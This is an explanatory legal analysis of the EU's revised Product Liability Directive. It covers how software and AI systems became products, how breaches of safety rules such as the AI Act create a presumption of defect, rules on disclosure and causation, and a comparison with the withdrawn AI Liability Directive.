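# How the EU's revised Product Liability Directive turns breaches of safety law, including the AI Act, into a presumption of defect

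## Liability for defective products in EU law, and how software came under it

Product liability law lets people recover compensation from the businesses that made or supplied a product that injured them. In the European Union, Council Directive 85/374/EEC ("the 1985 directive") set common rules that made producers liable for defective goods whether or not they had been careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), replaces it for products that come onto the market from December 2026. The PLD puts software and artificial intelligence (AI) systems under the same liability rules as other products. It also ties compensation more closely to safety law by requiring courts to presume a product defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

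### Strict liability and what a claimant must prove

In most injury claims, the claimant has to prove fault by showing that the defendant breached a duty of care, for example by skipping a test that a careful developer would have run. National law mostly determines what care requires. Under strict, or no-fault, liability, a manufacturer that did everything a careful firm would do still has to pay if its product was defective and the defect hurt someone. The European Parliament and Council defend strict liability in recital 2 of the revised directive (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a directive's articles) as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technological production fairly.

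Although liability is strict, Article 10(1) of the PLD requires the claimant to prove that the product was defective, that he or she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. National law sets the standard of proof. If a diabetic ends up in hospital after taking an insulin dose recommended by a phone app, the patient does not have to prove that the developer was careless, but must still show that the app was unsafe and that its recommendation, rather than a missed meal or a mistyped reading, caused the collapse.

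Article 2(4) preserves claims on other grounds, so the same patient could also sue in contract or for negligence, though it is less certain how well this works in each country. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states, describes it as unsettled whether claimants in Germany can still use fault-based tort law alongside the new regime.

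### Why software was in doubt, and what the PLD now covers

The 1985 directive defined a product as any movable and explicitly included electricity. Embedded code caused little trouble, because if faulty software made a car brake late, the car was defective. It was less clear whether software on its own was a product. On a narrow reading, a movable is a physical thing, and the explicit mention of electricity suggested that other intangibles were excluded. But a program on a disk came in physical form, and it seemed arbitrary for an injured person's rights to depend on whether the buyer had used a disk or a download. Cloud software, which the user never possesses, looked more like a service, and the 1985 directive did not cover services. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged in recital 3 of the PLD that new technologies, including AI, had led to "inconsistencies and legal uncertainty",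 in particular over the meaning of "product".

Article 4(1) settles the argument over software by including it in the definition of a product, along with electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files (the templates that drive machines such as 3D printers). According to recital 13, software is a product whether it is supplied on a device, over a network, in the cloud or as a subscription service. The PLD does not apply to services as such, but a digital service counts as a component if the manufacturer controls it and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Recital 17 gives the example of live traffic data in a navigation system, but internet access does not count as a component.

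Recital 13 also classes the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The provider is the business that develops the system and markets it under its own name. Recitals only guide interpretation, but the binding definition in Article 4(10) of the PLD has the same effect, because it covers anyone who develops a product or puts their name or trademark on it. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault for harm to people, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

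Two exclusions matter for AI. The first is for information, which is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of e-books or media files, or "mere source code". They cover an app that calculates the wrong dose, but not an e-book with a wrong dosage table. Courts will have to decide whether the rules cover a chatbot that gives the wrong dose, because its answer is information but the system that generates the answer is software.

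Free and open-source software is also outside the PLD if its developers create or supply it outside a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does taking personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's free component into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that component. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian blogger and software maker, doubts in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a free tool on a company's own website would qualify for the exemption. Article 4(7) of the PLD supports his view, because it treats supply in the course of business as commercial even when it is free of charge.

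Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer was largely responsible only for defects that existed when the product left its hands. The PLD keeps the corresponding defence in Article 11(1)(c), under which a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. That defence would rule out most liability for software that its maker patches every month. Article 11(2) therefore removes it where the defect results from software, an update, a related service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The ability to supply updates is enough to count as control. A firm that could have fixed a dangerous security hole and did not can therefore no longer defend itself by showing that the product was safe when sold. Under Recital 51, however, the PLD imposes no duty to issue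 updates, and a manufacturer is not liable for the lack of an update if the owner fails to install one it supplied.

### Defect and damage

Under Article 7(1) of the PLD, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that either a person is entitled to expect or EU or national law requires. The expectation test, carried over from the 1985 directive, is objective. The court considers what the public at large may expect, which is more for a life-sustaining medical device than for a toaster. It must weigh circumstances including foreseeable use, the product's ability to go on learning after sale, and relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. According to Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour stays liable when that behaviour causes harm. Warnings do not make an otherwise unsafe product safe, and the release of a better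 version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

The legal-requirements test is new, and it makes the content of safety law part of the definition of a defect. For AI systems, the obvious source of such law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the EU amended in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Act aims to protect safety and fundamental rights. It bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements, on matters such as accuracy, logging and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems in categories that it defines. Most of those duties fall on providers, and some on deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use a system professionally. Public authorities enforce the Act, largely through fines. The Act gives people injured by an AI system no right to compensation, so they have to seek it under liability law.

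Liability law in turn compensates only certain kinds of harm. The list in Article 6 of the PLD is closed:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property that the owner uses exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the data serve professional purposes.

The rules for property and data differ. A laptop that its owner uses both at home and for work is covered, but recital 22 excludes any files on it that the owner uses even partly for work. A claimant who has suffered one of these harms recovers all the resulting material losses, such as medical bills, lost income or the cost of restoring files, and also compensation for pain and suffering if national law allows it. Someone who can restore the files from a back-up at no cost has no material loss to claim. Jones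 Day's law firm commentary *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that the new rules also remove the €500 threshold for property damage and the caps on liability for personal injury.

The PLD does not cover financial losses without such harm. ActuIA gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

### Who can claim, and from whom

Only natural persons have a right to compensation, so a company whose warehouse burns down must rely on other law. Heirs can take over a claim, as can an insurer that has paid the victim, and a representative body can sue on behalf of several victims where the law permits. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable party. The right to compensation expires ten years after the product went on the market, or twenty-five if an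 injury was slow to emerge. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, and under recital 40 an AI system's continuous learning can amount to such a modification.

Article 8 of the PLD is built so that an injured person should nearly always find a defendant inside the EU.

| Defendant | When liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Whenever its product is defective, including through components whose integration it carried out or approved |
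| Component manufacturer | When its component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer controlled the integration |
| Business that substantially modifies a product | When it acts outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the modified product |
| Importer and authorised representative | When the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service provider (warehousing, packing, dispatch) | When the manufacturer is outside the EU and has neither an importer nor an authorised representative there |
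| Distributor | When the claimant cannot identify a liable business in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the request |
| Online platform | On the same terms as a distributor, if an average consumer would believe that the platform or a trader under its control supplied the product |

If several businesses are liable under the directive for the same damage, the claimant can recover the whole sum from any one of them, and none can use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. A business that merely uses AI is not among those the directive makes liable. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. In his view, she does not become a manufacturer, but she is liable for mistakes in the letters under the ordinary rules.

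### The start date and the state of transposition

The AI Act is a regulation and applies directly in every member state. The PLD is a directive, so each state must enact it in its own law (transposition). It entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and gave states until 9 December 2026 to do this. Article 3 forbids stricter or laxer national rules unless the PLD itself allows them. States may differ, for example, on the development risk defence, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Germany's bill kept the defence, and Finland's draft left it out. Some drafts depart further from the PLD. According to Faegre Drinker, Sweden's proposed definition of defect omitted the reference to mandatory safety requirements.

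Read literally, the PLD leaves a one-day gap between the old law and the new. Article 2(1) applies the PLD to products that come onto the market "after 9 December 2026", while Article 21 keeps the 1985 directive in force for products marketed "before that date", and recital 63 also uses "before". A product first sold on 9 December itself therefore falls under neither directive. National legislators have closed the gap in favour of the new law. Hungary's act covers products marketed on or after 9 December, and Austria's draft says "after 8 December". PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026) explains that the German bill also covered products marketed from 9 December. Older products stay under the old regime, although Jones Day warn that a later substantial modification or update may bring one under the PLD. Recital 40 supports this for substantial modifications.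 The case is weaker for routine patches, since under recital 58 ordinary updates do not affect the ten-year period.

By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted a law. Germany followed in the autumn. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), had its first reading in the Bundestag on 4 March. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), on the parliament's website, announced the final vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported the law's passage that week. The Federal Law Gazette published the law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky.

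Austria was running late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and consultation closed on 12 November, but on 4 December, five days before the deadline, the parliament's website still showed no government bill. France's progress is less clear. On 24 June Faegre Drinker listed it among thirteen states that had taken no meaningful public step. That count may be slightly too high, since Jones Day found published drafts in two of the thirteen, Lithuania and Poland, in the same month. On 20 October ActuIA was still telling French readers that the PLD awaited transposition.

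Claimants in a member state that misses the deadline cannot rely on the PLD against a private company, because a directive is addressed to member states and cannot by itself impose duties on private parties. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in *Faccini Dori* (1994). An Italian woman had signed up at Milan's central station for a language course, then tried to cancel under a consumer directive that Italy had not yet enacted. She could not rely on the directive against the company. An Austrian injured by a faulty app would be in the same position if the app came out after the deadline but before Austria's new law. The claim would fall under Austria's product liability act of 1988, without the PLD's presumptions.

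The court would have to interpret the 1988 act in line with the PLD as far as its wording allows. That may help with a broad term such as "defect", but it helps less with the definition of a product, which the Austrian act limits to movable physical things. The claimant could also sue the state for the loss caused by its delay, which the Court of Justice has allowed since *Francovich* (1991), but that requires a second lawsuit and separate proof of causation. Parliament could avoid these difficulties for such claimants by passing the law late but keeping the draft's cut-off date, so that the law covers products already on sale.

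## When a breach of safety law makes a product presumed defective

A claimant who sues over faulty software normally has to establish how safe the public may expect it to be and then show, usually with an expert's help, that it was less safe than that. Under the breach presumption in Article 10(2)(b) of the PLD, the claimant can instead prove that the product broke a relevant safety rule, and the product is then presumed defective unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. The legislators wrote in recital 46 that they aimed to "reinforce the close relationship between product safety rules and liability rules".

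### What the claimant has to show

The claimant must demonstrate that the product did not comply. The German bill, as printed by the Bundestag, translates "demonstrates" as *nachweist*, the usual word for proving a fact, so a plausible suspicion would not be enough there. No regulator needs to have acted first, though an official finding would help. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires the Commission's AI Office to publish any decision that an AI system it supervises breaks the Act, and to name the company. The PLD does not make such a decision binding on a civil court, but a claimant could use it as evidence.

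The court takes a recall into account when it assesses defectiveness, but under recital 34 a recall should not in itself create a presumption of defect. Manufacturers sometimes recall products as a precaution, and an automatic presumption would discourage such recalls. A recall notice could still help to prove a breach of safety law if the manufacturer admits in it that the product lacked a legally required safeguard.

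The rule must also be a mandatory product safety requirement in EU or national law. Voluntary codes and the manufacturer's own promises do not qualify, although they may affect what the public can expect. The PLD does not define "product safety requirement", but recital 46 mentions the EU's General Product Safety Regulation as a source of such rules. The recital also gives the example, relevant to AI, of a product that is non-compliant because it lacks legally required means of logging information about its operation.

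The protective-purpose condition links the rule to the harm. If a connected heater breaches radio spectrum rules and also sets fire to a flat, the breach creates no presumption about the fire, because spectrum rules exist to prevent interference. It is less clear how closely the rule's purpose must match the accident. A log helps people find out what went wrong and correct it, but does not itself prevent injury. If a missing log can trigger the presumption, the rule presumably does not have to be aimed at the particular accident. The German bill supports this reading, since its test is whether the rule protects against the risk of injury to an interest such as health or property.

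Many of the AI Act's rules protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Article 10 of the AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. Article 10(2)(b) of the Directive does not require a rule's only purpose to be preventing physical harm. If a hospital triage system trained mostly on data from men underrates a woman's heart attack symptoms and she dies waiting, her heirs should be able to rely on the presumption, because the AI Act's rule was meant to protect her life as well as her right to equal treatment.

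If a biased recruitment tool had rejected the same woman, its provider might have breached the same article, but recital 24 excludes claims for discrimination alone. If the rejection had made her clinically depressed, she would have suffered a kind of damage the PLD covers. She would still have to persuade the court that the rules for recruitment systems were meant to prevent illness, which would be difficult.

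### How well the AI Act's duties fit

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act (Chapter III, Section 2) set requirements for high-risk systems. Other parts of the Act impose obligations on businesses that develop or use AI. The table sorts the main duties by how well they fit the breach presumption.

| Duty | What it demands | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | A system that performs reliably and withstands errors and attacks | Strong |
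| Data governance (Article 10) | Suitable, representative data and checks for bias | Strong if poor data made the system dangerous |
| Logging (Article 12) | A system that can record events automatically | Strong, because of recital 46 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system | Strong, but disputed |
| Risk management (Article 9) | A continuous process of finding and reducing risks | Disputed |
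| Technical documentation (Article 11) | A file showing that the system complies | Disputed, and weaker |
| General-purpose model duties (Articles 53 and 55) | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the most powerful models, also risk mitigation and security | Weak for Article 53, arguable for Article 55 |
| Deployer duties (Article 26) | Following the instructions, assigning human overseers, keeping logs | Poor |
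| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Bans on certain systems and uses | Varies with the ban |

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are components of many other products. Article 55 applies to models that pose "systemic" risks, which Reed Smith, a law firm, notes include negative effects on public health and safety. A claimant could therefore argue that the article aims to prevent injury. The defendant would reply that it concerns large-scale dangers to society, and that a fault in an app built on the model does not mean the model breaches it.

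Deployer duties fit the presumption poorly because they concern how a system is used. A hospital that ignores the instructions breaks Article 26 even if the system is faultless. Chambers' *The EU's approach to AI liability* points out that a deployer risks becoming a manufacturer if it modifies or rebrands an AI product. In that case, the presumption depends on whether the product met the requirements for products.

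Among the prohibited practices, the ban on manipulative systems that cause significant harm can plausibly cover physical or psychological injury. The ban on social scoring by authorities and companies mainly protects people from unfair treatment, so it will rarely help a claimant under the PLD.

### The dispute over process duties

*Product Risks Today* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, separates rules about the product from rules about the provider's procedures. The product rules include those on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, data governance and transparency. The procedural rules cover risk management, documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment (the check before a system goes on sale) and post-market monitoring. Freshfields argues that the procedural rules should not count as safety requirements under the PLD, because breaching them does not necessarily make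 the product unsafe. It concedes that the wording does not settle the question, and its analysis is inconsistent, since it later gives a missing risk management system as an example of a breach that can trigger the presumption.

The EU chapter of Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026) also argues that breaching a purely formal requirement will typically not be enough to trigger the presumption. Freshfields wrote that chapter too, so it is not independent support. Freshfields infers from recital 34 that a requirement must be "substantial on the merits", but the recital contains no such test, and its statement about presumptions concerns recalls and other interventions.

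Other law firms read the presumption more broadly. Reed Smith believes that deficiencies in conformity assessment or technical documentation could trigger it. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU product liability reform*, it applies when a product doesn't meet the mandatory safety requirements of the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products.

The wording of Article 10(2)(b) gives Freshfields some support, because it requires the product itself to be non-compliant. A company can fail to report an accident to the authorities even when every unit it sells meets every technical rule. The logging example in recital 46 also concerns something missing from the product.

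The wording of the AI Act, however, conflicts with how Freshfields sorts the duties. Article 8 requires high-risk *systems* to comply with all of Section 2, including the articles on risk management and documentation, so a system without a risk management process is itself non-compliant. Article 9 also affects the design, because providers must reduce risks as far as technically feasible and leave only an acceptable remainder. Human oversight hardly belongs among the processes, because Article 14 requires providers to build the system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively. If an operator cannot stop a dangerous system because it has no stop function, the product lacks a feature that the law requires.

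The better dividing line is therefore between Section 2 and the obligations that the Act imposes on businesses elsewhere. Risk management would count, while quality management, conformity assessment and post-market monitoring would not. Documentation is borderline because it belongs to Section 2, but its main purpose is to let authorities check compliance, so a court could hold that it does not protect anyone from injury. The claimant would answer that a log does not directly prevent injuries either.

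The dispute matters because procedural breaches are often the easiest to prove. Whether a technical file exists is a yes-or-no question, but Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and gives no figure. To prove a breach of Article 15, a claimant will need expert evidence of what was appropriate, and will then have shown much of what is needed to prove a defect without the presumption.

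### A defect, or only a presumed one?

The presumption also seems to conflict with Article 7(1), under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. A claimant who proves a breach of safety law would then have proved the defect already, leaving nothing to presume or rebut. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, argued in written evidence to the Bundestag in April 2026 that a breach cannot both establish a defect and merely raise a presumption of one. The German bill copied both provisions, which Wagner thought understandable because the EU's Court of Justice will have to resolve the contradiction.

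The Commission's 2022 proposal (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*) defined a defect only by the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Under that definition, a breach of safety law was evidence of a defect, which the manufacturer could rebut by showing that the product met that expectation. The final directive kept the presumption of defect and added a second test, whether the product provides the safety that the law requires.

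The presumption becomes redundant if the Court of Justice gives priority to Article 7(1), while the new words in Article 7(1) add little if it gives priority to Article 10. The Court could avoid both results by distinguishing between kinds of rules. Some rules fix how safe a product must be, such as a limit on the current that a charger may leak. A charger that exceeds the limit lacks the required safety, so it is defective without any need for a presumption. Other rules require measures that help make a product safe, such as keeping a log. A system without a log may still be safe, so the missing log would only raise a presumption of defect.

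This reading fits the logging example and leaves the defendant something to rebut, as Article 10(5) requires. Under it, a missing risk management process could also raise a presumption of defect without automatically being a defect. The rule's purpose would matter in both situations, since Wagner thinks the purpose must be examined even if the breach itself is the defect.

### What the manufacturer can prove in reply

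A manufacturer can try to prevent the presumption, for instance by showing that its system is not high-risk or that the rule serves a different purpose. Once the presumption arises, the manufacturer must prove that the product was safe enough despite the breach. The notes to the German bill refer to the general civil procedure rule on presumptions, which requires proof of the contrary, so raising doubts is not enough.

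A provider that left out the required logging could try to rebut the presumption with test results showing that its system performed safely, or with evidence that another safeguard served the same purpose. Proving that it was careful would not help, because liability is strict. A provider that neglected its technical documentation may find rebuttal especially hard, because the missing documentation would have been its best evidence. Any defendant can also deny that the defect caused the injury, which is a separate issue.

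Compliance with the law is not a general defence. Article 7(1) joins its two tests with "or", so a product that meets every legal requirement is still defective if it is less safe than the public may expect. Mason Hayes & Curran's *AI and Digital Health Products* describes compliance with the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules as a factor to be weighed.

Technical standards offer even less certainty. Under the AI Act, a system that follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued, on the basis of the 2022 proposals, that claims over such systems would become much more difficult, if not impossible. They will be harder, because the claimant will struggle to prove a breach, but they will still be possible under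 the public-expectation test. A system might score well on every metric in a standard and still fail dangerously in a situation the metrics do not cover.

The same paper pointed to the defence for defects caused by compliance with mandatory rules. This defence, now Article 11(1)(d) of the final directive, is narrow. According to recital 49, compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect. A manufacturer could use the defence if, for example, the law prescribed a particular coolant that turned out to be toxic. The AI Act mostly sets goals and leaves the design to the provider, so few providers will be able to argue that it forced them to build a dangerous system. Following a voluntary standard should not qualify either.

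The development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) is narrow too. Under recital 52, whether a defect was discoverable depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. The relevant period includes the time when the manufacturer keeps control of the product. According to the notes to the German bill, such a manufacturer must therefore keep following the science and fix defects that become discoverable later. For a provider that can still update its system, the period would run until the day of the accident.

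Wagner knows of no case in 40 years of German practice in which a manufacturer succeeded with this defence. The defence seems even less likely to succeed after a breach of safety law, because a rule aimed at a risk suggests that the risk was already known. Member states that already exclude the defence may continue to do so. Under Article 18, a state introducing a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of products, justify it in the public interest and notify the Commission.

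### Which rules can trigger the presumption now

In May 2026 the European Parliament and Council corrected Article 2(1) of the revised Product Liability Directive to read "after 8 December 2026", which closed the one-day gap before the directive's start.

Most of the AI Act duties in the table do not yet apply. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, along with the related duties of providers and deployers, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

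- 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Some products will be exempt from the requirements for much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market on the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, a single unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A diagnostic system launched for private clinics in 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2032 without ever having to meet the high-risk requirements. A patient injured by it could not rely on those requirements to establish the presumption of defect. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August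 2030.

The regulation also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI built into another product is high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or efficiency, does not qualify. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, whatever its purpose. An injured claimant will cite the injury as evidence of that danger.

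AI in machinery has moved almost entirely out of the AI Act. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The move need not weaken the presumption, because Article 10(2)(b) covers safety requirements in any EU or national law. A person injured by a robot would cite the Machinery Regulation instead. That regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Chambers, and requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to log safety-relevant decisions and allow human intervention.

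The AI Act's original bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks them if it markets a system for that purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards.

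These bans fit the breach presumption well, because safeguards are part of the product and the amending regulation's recitals mention lasting psychological harm. A woman who becomes clinically ill after someone "undresses" her photograph with such an app could argue that the app is presumed defective. She might first have to show that the PLD's exclusion of information does not apply. Wagner believes the exclusion covers a chatbot's wrong medical advice, and a defendant could argue that the same reasoning applies to generated images.

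For most other injuries, claimants will have to rely on laws other than the AI Act for now. The General Product Safety Regulation has applied to consumer products since December 2024, and its safety criteria include cybersecurity and a product's ability to learn. But its core rule is that products must be safe. A claimant who relies on that rule has to prove that the product was unsafe, which the presumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

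More specific rules are more useful to claimants. The EU's medical device rules already apply to many health apps. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require new connected products to have secure default settings. If every unit of a smart lock then comes with the same password, and a burglar uses it to get in and injures the owner, the breach will be easy to prove. The Act's duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents have applied since September 2026, but breaching them is much less likely to trigger the presumption because they concern the manufacturer's conduct after the sale.

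## Access to evidence and proof of causation, compared with the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The breach presumption establishes only that a product was defective. To use it, the claimant must first find out that the product breached a safety rule, and the proof may be in the manufacturer's files. The claimant must then connect the defect to the injury. Claims under the 1985 directive often failed for lack of such proof.

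### How often claims failed for lack of proof

Consultants for the Commission's 2018 evaluation of the 1985 directive found 798 court claims across the 28 member states from 2000 to 2016. Claimants won 476, about 60%. Of the claims that courts rejected, 32% failed because the claimant could not prove the defect, and another 21% because the claimant could not prove that the defect caused the damage. Together these were 53% of rejections, or roughly one in five of all claims. Manufacturers' defences accounted for only 10% of rejections. The Commission repeated the 53% figure in its 2022 impact assessment for the revised PLD.

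The sample has weaknesses. The consultants relied on national databases of uneven quality, and the French ones left out first-instance rulings. The sample also omits people who settled or who never sued because they lacked evidence. Some of the failed claims presumably concerned safe products. The sample contains almost nothing on software. The one case about newer digital technology came from Bulgaria, where a claimant sought about €800 for files lost on a faulty storage device but could not prove that the files had ever been on it.

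In the consultation for the 2022 assessment, 135 of 139 consumer groups, other non-governmental organisations and members of the public thought that, to a large or very large extent, technical complexity made liability hard to prove. Among businesses, 45 of 101 agreed.

In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), about a man who developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination, the EU's Court of Justice had already let national courts infer a causal link from strong circumstantial evidence without scientific proof. But it did not let them presume the link automatically whenever certain facts were present. The PLD goes further by requiring courts to presume a defect or a causal link under set conditions.

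### Disclosure of the manufacturer's evidence

Article 9 of the PLD allows a claimant who has sued to obtain relevant evidence that the defendant holds. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, which is well short of proving it. A medical report and a screenshot of the app's advice might be enough.

Under recital 42, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has, as well as hand over existing ones. The provider of a diagnostic AI system, for example, might have to list every test case in which the system missed a particular illness. The court can also require the defendant to present evidence in an easily understandable form if the cost and effort are proportionate, so handing over a million lines of raw data may not be enough.

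Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and should not allow non-specific searches (recital 42). National law determines how specific a request must be, and the 2022 assessment found wide differences. Sweden let parties ask for any document, while Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland required them to name the one they wanted. An injured person may not know what documents an AI company keeps, but the AI Act lists the records that providers of high-risk systems must have, so the claimant can ask for those by name.

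A court can order disclosure of trade secrets, but it takes them into account when deciding what is proportionate. It can then restrict who sees the documents or attends the hearing, or order redacted copies. Defendants also have a right to evidence, so a manufacturer might ask for the claimant's phone records to show that the claimant dismissed a warning.

If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, Article 10(2)(a) requires the court to presume the product defective. This presumption does not extend to causation, even if the missing evidence concerned only how the accident happened. It also applies only to evidence at the defendant's disposal. If a provider's system never kept logs, there are none to disclose, so the claimant would have to argue instead that the missing logging function breached safety law.

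Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties, and disclosure before a lawsuit begins, to national law. The third-party limit matters particularly for AI, because the hospital or employer using the system often holds the records of an accident, and such a deployer is not normally a defendant under the PLD.

### How a court can presume causation

Article 10(3) requires the court to presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". If a laptop's battery is prone to overheating and the desk under it burns, the owner does not have to prove how the fire started. According to recital 47, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, which may not exist for a new kind of AI system.

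A presumed defect should be enough for this purpose, since presuming a fact means treating it as established. Defendants may object that the claimant is basing one presumption on another, but Article 10 does not forbid this.

Article 10(4) requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving them. Recital 48's examples of complexity include machine learning and a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that the difficulties are excessive but does not have to prove it or explain what makes the system hard to understand. The defendant can dispute the difficulties, the defect and the causal link.

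The PLD does not define "likely". In recital 48, the European Parliament and Council contrast it with the usual standard of proof, which "often calls for a high degree of probability", so it must mean something less than that. The obvious reading is a probability above 50%. This would help claimants in Germany, where the judge normally has to be convinced, but would add little in Ireland, where it is already the ordinary civil standard. Recital 48 also refers to "a likely cause", not the most likely one, which could allow a lower threshold. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide the threshold.

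Even with a threshold of 50%, the rule can favour claimants considerably. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a system is defective and a 60% chance that the defect, if it exists, caused the injury. Each is likely, so the court presumes both, although the chance that a defect caused the injury is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). The same calculation applies when courts apply the Irish standard to each element separately. According to recital 48, the aim is to avoid reversing the burden of proof, but once the claimant has shown that defect and causation are each likely, the defendant has to rebut the presumptions.

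### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), or AILD, proposed rules for claims based on fault. The Commission presented it together with its proposal for the PLD and withdrew it in October 2025. It would have kept each country's definition of fault and changed only how claimants obtain evidence and prove causation when an AI system is involved. It referred to the draft AI Act, which used the term "users" for deployers.

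Article 3 of the AILD, on disclosure, covered only high-risk systems, but for those it went further than the PLD. A person who had not yet sued could ask a provider or deployer for evidence and seek a court order if it refused. The request had to be plausible, and disclosure had to be proportionate. Claimants could also obtain evidence from providers and deployers they were not suing, after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. Courts could order the preservation of evidence, which the PLD does not provide for. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

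Article 4 dealt with the link between a person's fault and what the AI system did. The court would presume that link if:

- the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred;
- it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one;
- the claimant had shown that the output, or the lack of it, led to the damage.

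Under the withdrawn directive, only some breaches of the AI Act would have counted as fault by a provider of a high-risk system. Article 4(2) listed poor training data, lack of transparency, inadequate human oversight, insufficient accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and failure to correct or withdraw a non-compliant system. It did not separately list logging, technical documentation or risk management, though courts would have had to consider risk management when deciding whether the provider had met the listed duties. A deployer would have been at fault if it ignored the instructions for use or fed the system data irrelevant to its purpose.

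A provider or deployer of a high-risk system could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other AI systems, the presumption applied only if the link was excessively difficult to prove. It applied to private users only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. Any defendant could rebut the presumption.

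Recital 15 of the AILD contained a broader exclusion, for AI systems that only gave advice to a person who then made the decision. The European Commission saw no need to cover these cases because the claimant could trace the harm to a human act in the ordinary way. Much medical AI only gives advice in this way. The Commission's reasoning is doubtful, since a doctor who follows an opaque recommendation may be unable to explain why it was wrong.

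### Two regimes compared

| | PLD | AILD proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Strict, under EU rules | Fault-based, mainly under national law |
| Trigger for a presumption | Withheld evidence, breach of a safety rule or obvious malfunction (defect); a defect with typical damage (causation); excessive difficulty plus likelihood (either) | Breach of a duty of care that is reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output; for breach itself, disobeying a disclosure order |
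| What the court presumes | The defect, its link to the damage, or both | The link between fault and output; in disclosure cases, the breach of duty |
| What the claimant must still prove | The damage and the facts that trigger the presumption | The damage, its link to the output, and fault unless the court presumes it |
| Defendants | Manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain | Anyone at fault, including deployers and sometimes private users |
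| Damage | Death, injury, and damage to property or non-professional data | Whatever national law compensates, possibly including discrimination and purely financial loss |

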